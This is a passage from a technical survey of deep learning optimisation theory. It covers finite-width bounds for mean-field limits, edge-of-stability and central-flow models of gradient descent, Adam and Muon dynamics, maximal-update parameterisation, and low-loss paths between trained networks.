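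The proof does not extend to k = 2, because nearly all neurons then leave the saddle at about the same time, and the average effect of a displacement is too large at that moment. Polynomial width might not be enough on other tasks. If a constant fraction of the neurons came exponentially close to a saddle, as in the hand-built function of Du, Lee and colleagues, the errors of these neurons could grow exponentially. Glasgow and colleagues speculate that a very small amount of noise might prevent this.

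An infinite network can also behave differently from any network of polynomial width when its neurons are not restricted to unit length. With a homogeneous activation, neurons that start with an unusually large overlap can grow exponentially long and dominate the output. An infinite network contains such neurons and can learn the target in a time of order d^((k−2)/k), compared with d^((k−2)/2) for a network of polynomial width. For k = 4 these times are √d and d, and the faster one relies on neurons with a starting overlap of about d^(−1/4). With random starting directions, about one neuron in 50 million has such an overlap at d = 1,000, but only one in 10^23 at d = 10,000. A result about how fast the infinite network trains may therefore not apply to any network that could be built.

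### A bound for all time

The theorem of Glasgow and colleagues covers training until the loss reaches a chosen level, and it requires a finite teacher. Glasgow and Bruna remove both restrictions and assume nothing about the shape of the landscape near the optimum. They use the fact that the forces on a network's neurons are weak when the network is close to its target.

Since Ψ is an average with the network's error as a factor, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds all its curvatures by a constant C times √F, where F is now the infinite network's loss above the lowest attainable value. The amplification of errors therefore slows down as the loss falls. Over the whole of training, the local term multiplies an error by at most

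exp(C ∫ √F dt).

If the integral is finite, the factor stays bounded however long training lasts. Suppose C = 1. If F = (1 + t)^(−4), the integral is 1 and the factor never exceeds e, about 2.7. If F = (1 + t)^(−2), the integral grows like log t and the factor grows like t. If F = (1 + t)^(−1), the factor is already about 70 million at t = 100. The theorem therefore requires the loss to fall faster than t^(−2).

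Even without amplification, the real and ideal neurons can drift apart, because sampling error keeps pushing them and the pushes add up to a distance of order t/√m. The output stays close only if the drift is in directions that hardly affect it.

A single direction shows why it is. Let λ be the corresponding eigenvalue of the interaction Hessian, and let X be the drift in that direction. Moving the weights by X changes the output by √λ X. The sampling error acts on the weights through the output as well, so it pushes in this direction with a force of at most √λ ε, where ε is of order 1/√m. The drift follows

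dX/dt = −λX + √λ ε,

and approaches ε/√λ, which changes the output by ε. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 10^−6, the weights eventually drift by 10, but the output changes by only 0.01.

The interaction Hessian often has eigenvalues close to zero. It has infinitely many approaching zero if the activation is analytic but not a polynomial, and both the inputs and the final neuron distribution cover an open region. Glasgow and Bruna suspect that it may be impossible to obtain a bound on the weights for all time in such cases, so they bound only the output. This weaker bound is enough to transfer a convergence rate, since the loss depends only on the output.

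The drift still matters through second-order terms, which grow with it. The proof controls these terms only up to a time of about m^(1/6). After that, it relies on the finite network's loss never rising under gradient flow. If both networks are close to the target at time m^(1/6), they stay close to it and therefore to each other.

This last step determines the rate. If the infinite network's loss falls like t^(−c) with c > 2, it is about m^(−c/6) at time m^(1/6). The squared gap between the two networks is then, at all times and up to factors that do not depend on m and logarithms, at most

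m^(−min(1, c/6)).

| Loss of the infinite network | Bound on the squared gap | Extra width for a bound 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| t^(−2.4) | m^(−0.4) | 100,000 times |
| t^(−3) | m^(−0.5) | 10,000 times |
| t^(−4) | m^(−0.67) | 1,000 times |
| t^(−6) or faster | m^(−1) | 100 times |

An earlier result by Chen, Rotskoff, Bruna and Vanden-Eijnden (2020) also covers long times without noise, for losses that fall like t^(−4). It takes the width to infinity before the time, so it gives no bound for any particular width.

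### From a rate to a finite network

Glasgow and Bruna's theorem also covers training on finitely many samples with finite steps. If the infinite network's loss falls faster than t^(−2), possibly after an initial phase of length log d, a finite network reaches loss ε with polynomially many neurons, samples and steps in d and 1/ε. The bound is looser for the number of samples n and the step size η than for the width. In the general theorem, the samples contribute a term of about (d/n)^(1/4) and the step size a term of about √η. Ignoring constants, reducing each term to 0.01 requires 10^8 × d samples and a step size of 10^−4.

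The theorem requires a smooth activation that grows at most linearly, such as a smoothed ReLU, and it covers training only the hidden weights. Glasgow and Bruna expect it to hold also when both layers are trained, but they have not checked every detail.

The constants are enormous. If the loss starts falling like t^(−c) only after an initial phase of length B, the bound contains the factor

exp(20C(B + c/(c − 2))),

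which multiplies the required width. The theorem assumes that C and B are at least 1, so this factor is always above e^40, or about 10^17. It also explains why the initial phase must be short. If B is of order log d, the factor is polynomial in d. For targets with information exponent 3 or more, B is a power of d and the factor is exponential. Glasgow, Wu and Bruna can handle such long plateaus, but only for a finite teacher, and neither theorem covers a long plateau followed by slow convergence to a continuous distribution of neurons.

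When the decay is exactly t^(−2), Glasgow and Bruna still prove a bound that holds for all time, but the exponent of m is 1/(3 + 5C), or 1/8 for C = 1. For slower decay, they leave open whether a better proof exists or whether finite networks actually move away from the limit.

### Which targets satisfy the decay condition

Each neuron's speed is at most a constant times √F, so if the integral of √F over time is finite, each neuron travels only a finite distance and must converge. The distribution the neurons approach reproduces the target exactly, so an infinitely wide network with finite weights can represent the target.

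This excludes the rough targets of Wojtowytsch and E. Their lower bound prevents the loss from falling reliably faster than t^(−4/(d−2)), which is slower than t^(−2) in more than four dimensions. An infinite network may still learn such a target eventually, but the theorem does not give a width at which a finite network follows the infinite one throughout training.

Smooth targets do better, but sometimes only slightly. The local rate that Chizat, Colombo and colleagues proved for ReLU networks is always faster than t^(−2), but with 100 input dimensions and the least smoothness allowed, it is only t^(−2.02). With c = 2.02, c/(c − 2) is 101, and the factor in the width is at least e^2040, or about 10^886. Faster decay improves the bound until the rate reaches t^(−6), which would require the starting density to have 249 derivatives instead of 50. ReLU is also not smooth enough for Glasgow and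 Bruna's proof, so combining the two theorems would require more work even for smooth targets.

Glasgow and Bruna tested the decay condition on synthetic tasks, using 32,768 ReLU neurons to approximate the infinite network. The target depended on one input coordinate, and a parameter γ set how smooth the teacher's neuron distribution was in two dimensions. With two inputs, theory predicts that F decays locally as t^(−(γ+1)), which makes γ = 1 borderline for the integral of √F to converge. In the experiments, the integral kept growing for γ = 1 but levelled off for γ = 2, 4 and 8. With 128 inputs, it levelled off for all four values.

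These runs lasted 512 time units, which is too short to establish that an integral converges. In a separate simulation with three-dimensional neurons, a singular teacher distribution violated the condition, but the network still converged to the global minimum. Glasgow and Bruna also point out that the loss on many tasks falls more slowly than t^(−2), judging by measured scaling laws.

### Noise and deep residual networks

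Adding noise to every neuron gives bounds that hold for all time without this condition on the loss. In mean-field Langevin dynamics, a log-Sobolev inequality makes past errors decay exponentially. Suppose the distance between the m real neurons and ideal neurons that follow the infinite-width limit shrinks at rate a, while sampling adds an error of 1/√m per unit of time. Then the distance never exceeds 1/(a√m), which is 0.01 for a = 0.1 and a million neurons.

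Suzuki, Nitanda and Wu proved an error bound of order 1/m that holds uniformly over time for noisy two-layer networks, according to Glasgow and Bruna. Chen, Lin, Ren and Wang obtained similar bounds on the distance between the neuron distributions. With noise, the required width no longer grows exponentially with the training time, but when the noise is weak, the training time itself can be exponential.

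In deep residual networks, depth can partly replace width. Each layer of such a network adds a small correction to the vector it receives. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, studied networks with L layers and m hidden neurons in each. Random errors from different layers partly cancel, so the network approaches its limit as L goes to infinity, even if m stays fixed. With the vector's dimension fixed and a scaling that allows feature learning, the error in the output after a fixed number of gradient steps is of order

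1/L + 1/√(Lm).

The first term is the error from replacing a continuous change with L separate layers, and the second is the sampling error over all Lm neurons. For 100 layers of 1,000 neurons, the terms are 0.01 and about 0.003, so extra width would help little. The bound holds for a fixed number of training steps, so it does not guarantee that a network of a given size follows the limit long enough to reach a low loss.

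## Do the theories describe networks as they are trained in practice?

The theories only partly describe training in practice. With ordinary step sizes, gradient descent enters regions where the curvature is too high for the standard convergence arguments, yet the loss keeps falling. Wide networks can follow the feature-learning limit closely on an easy task, but on harder tasks extra width keeps lowering the loss. Newer models predict some real training runs accurately, but they have no proved error bound and no convergence rate.

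### The threshold 2/η

Most convergence proofs use gradient flow or very small steps. A quadratic loss in one variable, F = ½Sx² with curvature S > 0, shows how large a step can be. Gradient descent gives

x(t+1) = x(t) − ηSx(t) = (1 − ηS)x(t).

If S is below 2/η, the factor 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, and x shrinks. If S is above 2/η, x changes sign at every step and grows. For η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. Over 100 steps, a curvature of 190 shrinks x by a factor of about 38,000, while a curvature of 210 makes it about 14,000 times larger.

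With many weights, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. The classical guarantee that every step lowers the loss requires the sharpness to stay below 2/η along the path.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness during full-batch training. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With η = 2/600, the sharpness rose for most of the run but stayed below the threshold of 600. With η = 0.01, it reached the threshold of 200. The weights then oscillated increasingly strongly along the direction of greatest curvature, as the quadratic predicts, and the loss jumped after about 215 steps. But training did not diverge. The sharpness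 stayed at or just above 200, and the loss fell unevenly for the rest of the run. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability.

Cutting the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run made the sharpness immediately start rising towards the new threshold, so the larger step size had evidently been limiting it. The sharpness also settled near 2/η in ten other networks trained on the same images, in deep linear networks, and in a transformer language model trained on the text collection WikiText-2.

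Training can keep the sharpness below the threshold, but it is slow. For a VGG image network on all of CIFAR-10, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues computed the gradient flow numerically and saw the sharpness rise from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping the threshold above this peak requires a step size below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, it took 329 steps. A theorem that requires the smaller step size therefore describes a run about 50 times as long as one a practitioner would choose.

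Requiring every step to lower the loss, as Mu and Klabjan's step-size rule does, can also make training less effective. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues tried setting η to 1 divided by the current sharpness, which ensures a decrease at each step. A fixed η of 1 divided by the initial sharpness often raised the loss but still performed clearly better.

Below the threshold, gradient descent followed gradient flow closely in many of the networks tested, but not in the transformer or the deep linear network.

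### Why training does not diverge

The toy network f(x) = awx with the example x = 1, y = 1 shows how oscillations can stop themselves. At a global minimum, where aw = 1, the sharpness is a² + w². Gradient flow keeps a² − w² constant, but a step of size η multiplies it by

1 − η²(aw − 1)².

While the weights oscillate around the minima, a² − w² shrinks. The two weights become more alike, which lowers the sharpness.

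With η = 0.5, the threshold is 4. Suppose gradient descent starts at a = 2, w = 0.51, close to a minimum with sharpness 4.25. The loss rises from 0.0002 to about 0.02 in roughly 25 steps. By then a² − w² has shrunk enough for the oscillations to die out, and gradient descent converges to a different minimum, with sharpness about 3.75. Gradient flow from the same point would have converged to the sharper minimum nearby.

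Damian and colleagues explained the effect for general losses with a third-order expansion. If the weights are displaced by x along the sharpest direction u from their average position θ, the gradient there is approximately

∇F(θ) + xSu + ½x²∇S(θ).

The second term drives the oscillation. The third term has the same sign on both sides of the average position, so each step also moves the weights towards lower sharpness.

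Full proofs exist for particular functions. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function and proved why training from a large region of starting points ends with a sharpness just below 2/η. It is less clear why the sharpness rises. Simon and colleagues note that there are proofs for deep linear networks, but still no quantitative explanation for realistic nonlinear networks.

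### Central flows

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, model the average path of the weights instead of each oscillation. Averaging the expanded gradient over time removes the term xSu, because x averages to zero, but the term with x² remains. If σ² is the average of x², the averaged weights follow

dθ/dt = −η[∇F(θ) + ½σ²∇S(θ)].

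Here one unit of time corresponds to one step. The oscillations thus act as a penalty on sharpness. Since the sharpness stays at 2/η, only one strength of the penalty is possible:

σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇F⟩/‖∇S‖².

When several eigenvalues reach the threshold, a covariance matrix replaces σ². The central flow is ordinary gradient flow when no eigenvalue has reached the threshold.

One set of experiments compared gradient descent with its central flow, starting both from the same weights. It covered six architectures, including a convolutional network, a vision transformer and the sequence model Mamba, trained on part of CIFAR-10 or on a synthetic sorting task. In a vision transformer with η = 0.01, the sharpness reached 2/η = 200 after about 2,900 steps, and a second Hessian eigenvalue reached the same value about 700 steps later. Gradient descent's weights stayed close to the central flow throughout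 but moved far from gradient flow.

The central flow also predicted the size of the oscillations and the smoothed loss curve. The measured loss is higher than the loss on the central flow because the weights oscillate between the walls of a valley while their average follows the floor. With one oscillating direction, the predicted difference is σ²/η.

The predictions were worse with larger step sizes, after large spikes in training, and with ReLU instead of a smooth activation. They were usually better for squared error than for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The derivation is informal and covers only full-batch training without momentum. The flow requires so much computation that the tests used small networks.

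Even an exact central flow would not provide a convergence rate. Cohen, Damian and colleagues prove that the loss never rises along the flow and falls no faster than the full gradient allows. A rate also requires a lower bound on how fast the loss falls. The flow removes the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness, so a proof would have to show that the remaining part is large relative to the loss. They do not attempt this because they aim to describe training locally rather than to bound its total length.

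### Adaptive optimisers and language models

RMSProp, an adaptive optimiser, divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. The sharpness after this rescaling also settles at a threshold. Cohen, Damian and colleagues found that the central flow for RMSProp is accurate, though slightly less so than the one for gradient descent. When they switched off the flow's curvature penalty, the weights moved into sharper regions, where RMSProp takes smaller steps, and training slowed. In plain gradient descent, by contrast, the penalty makes the loss fall more slowly.

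Adam combines this rescaling with momentum, a running average of past gradients. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) follows the midpoint between consecutive iterates together with the "rod" that connects them. For Adam and seven related optimisers, this model tracked the weights much more accurately than a flow that leaves out the oscillations.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues report that under SGD the sharpness need not settle at any fixed value, although large steps and small batches both keep it lower. Models of SGD based on stochastic differential equations do not explain this behavior, because with full batches they reduce to gradient flow.

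Large language models show similar behaviour. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kalra and colleagues observed rising sharpness and edge-of-stability behaviour in models of up to 7 billion parameters trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Cai and colleagues found such signs to be common but not universal.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained language models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters using Muon without momentum. Muon is an optimiser that sets all nonzero singular values of each gradient matrix to approximately one. When gradient descent runs on a one-dimensional quadratic with a curvature of exactly 2/η, the loss stays the same from one step to the next and each step reverses the previous one. With Muon, the loss could stay the same even when successive steps were far from opposite. A sharpness measure adapted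 to Muon still levelled off.

In the 22- and 130-million-parameter models, raising the learning rate partway through training could increase the loss at first but lower the validation loss at the end of the schedule. A proof that requires the loss to fall at every step would not cover such a run.

*Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026) tested Muon on CIFAR-10 using the sharpness measure used for Adam and RMSProp. Muon remained stable above the threshold that limits those optimisers, but its own stability boundary is still unknown.

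### Finite networks and infinite-width limits

The sharpness measurements are evidence against the NTK limit as a description of standard networks. If the features were frozen, the Hessian would barely change, but in the VGG network the sharpness rose about 350-fold. However, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that sharpness rises less in wider networks, as the NTK limit predicts.

The NTK also differs from finite networks in accuracy. In 2019, Arora, Du, Salakhutdinov and others computed the exact NTK of an infinitely wide convolutional network. It classified about 77 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, roughly six percentage points less than a finite network of the same design.

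Golikov (2020) asked which other limits are possible in *Towards a General Theory of Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Classifiers*. Suppose the output of a network with one hidden layer of m neurons is scaled by m^q, and the step sizes are chosen so that the output changes by a finite amount. The relative change of each weight is of order m^(−1−q). For 10,000 neurons, this is 0.01 at q = −½, the NTK scaling, and 0.1 at q = −¾. At q = −1, the mean-field scaling, the relative change no longer shrinks with width. Scalings between the NTK and mean-field values can lead to limits that match neither theory.

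The mean-field theorems for gradient descent let the number of steps grow with the width, so that training becomes continuous. Golikov kept the number of steps fixed and found that the resulting limit approximates finite networks better than the NTK limit does, unless the learning rate is very small. With more than two hidden layers and initial weights of mean zero, gradient descent has no useful limit of this kind, but RMSProp does.

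Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested the feature-learning limit in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths at Realistic Scales* by training networks of different widths on a stream of fresh data. On CIFAR-5m, a large synthetic data set resembling CIFAR-10, wide networks had nearly the same loss curves throughout training and agreed in their predictions for individual images. On ImageNet and in language modelling, the curves agreed early on but later separated, and narrower networks had higher losses. Averaging the outputs of several networks removes the part of this difference that came from random variation between starting weights, but an average of narrow networks still did worse than one wide network.

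Scaling laws also hold for large language models, whose test loss falls as a power of the number of parameters. Simon and colleagues point out that an infinitely large network can fit a fixed data set perfectly, so a limit with fixed data does not explain this dependence on size. They suggest letting the data set and the model grow together.

The Discretization Hypothesis is the belief that finite networks are noisy approximations to infinite ones. Nobody has proved it or even stated it precisely. A benefit of finite size that could not be achieved in any other way would refute it.

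### Maximal-update parameterisation

Infinite-width analysis helps practitioners choose learning rates. Maximal-update parameterisation (μP) specifies how the initial weights and learning rates should change with width so that all layers keep learning features.

A neuron receives inputs of order one from m neurons in the layer below. Its initial weights have random signs and a size of about 1/√m, so the m contributions add up to order one. Adam changes each weight by about the learning rate η per step, and these changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so the sum changes by about ηm. To keep this change at order one, η must shrink like 1/m. Going from 256 to 8,192 neurons therefore means dividing the learning rate for these weights by 32.

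Yang and colleagues tested this on transformers of different widths trained on WikiText-2. As Simon and colleagues recount, the best learning rate fell as width increased under the standard parameterisation but stayed almost constant under μP, apart from the prescribed width factors. Engineers can therefore tune a small model and reuse its settings for a large one. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters, transferred the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results for that size. The tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model.

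Successful transfer shows that the best learning rate settles down as the width grows. It does not show that the loss has settled down or that it will become low. Suppose the loss after a fixed number of steps were

A(m) + (log η − log η*)².

The best learning rate would be η* at every width, whatever the value of A(m).

The theory also does not specify how wide the small model has to be. Simon and colleagues note that practical widths are far smaller than the number of training samples, and that the usefulness of transfer depends on how quickly the best settings stabilise as width grows. Studies from 2024 and 2025 suggest that a few spectral statistics largely determine these settings and stabilise at moderate widths. Even the right limit is uncertain for depth, because scaling each residual layer by 1/L or by 1/√L leads to qualitatively different solutions in transformers.

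### Low-loss paths between solutions

Researchers cannot search an entire loss surface for bad minima, but they can test whether low-loss paths connect separately trained networks. In 2018, two groups, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues, independently trained pairs of image networks from different random weights. The loss was high along the straight line between each pair's final weights, but both groups found curved paths between the same endpoints along which the loss stayed nearly as low as at the ends.

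In the toy network f(x) = awx, the global minima form a hyperbola. Following a branch from one minimum to another keeps the loss at zero, but the loss rises above zero on the straight line between them.

These results make it unlikely that the solutions found in practice lie in separate valleys. They do not rule out bad minima elsewhere, because the experiments begin with networks that have already trained successfully.

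Results showing that low-loss paths connect solutions do not give a convergence rate, because the search for a path starts from two known solutions, whereas training has to find one. For example, in the product of four scalar weights, all zero-loss settings with positive weights are connected, yet gradient flow from small weights still spends a very long time near the saddle at zero.

### Predicting typical behaviour or bounding the worst case

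In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that a theory of deep learning should resemble physics by predicting the average behaviour of coarse quantities, such as the loss or the sharpness, and by putting accurate predictions ahead of rigorous worst-case bounds. Researchers can record every weight and gradient of a training run, so wrong predictions are easy to detect. Real data also have regularities that worst-case bounds ignore, such as the power-law spectra of images and the word frequencies of natural languages. Simon and colleagues accept that such a theory would fail in some small or handcrafted cases.

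Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, describes a similar standard among physicists, "mechanisms and toy models over theorems", and considers it suitable for a field where experiment is far ahead of theory.

The main objection is that without a proved error bound, we can't tell in advance when a prediction will fail. Cohen, Damian and colleagues had to run experiments to find that ReLU and large steps make central flows less accurate. Such tests are hardest for the largest models, where central flows take too much compute to calculate and checking a transferred learning rate would require the large training runs that transfer is meant to avoid.

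A prediction can also fail after a tiny change in the settings. Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, ran gradient descent on the function

x² + 0.2 cos(20πx)

with step sizes between 0 and 1.5. The step sizes that lead to divergence are finely interleaved with those that do not. Liu divided the range into small intervals and counted those with different outcomes at their two ends. According to the fitted law, making the intervals a million times smaller reduces the share with different outcomes by only about 5 per cent. An earlier experiment had found a fractal boundary of this kind for a two-layer network.

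However, a proved bound helps little if it is far too loose. Existing bounds on the distance between gradient descent and gradient flow grow exponentially with time, but Cohen, Damian and colleagues find that the two stay much closer in practice as long as the sharpness is below 2/η. Finite-width error bounds can require more neurons than any computer could hold. Simon and colleagues also want the limits of a theory to be stated explicitly. For central flows, this would mean finding realistic conditions under which the averaging argument can be made into a proof. Cohen, Damian and colleagues list this as future work.
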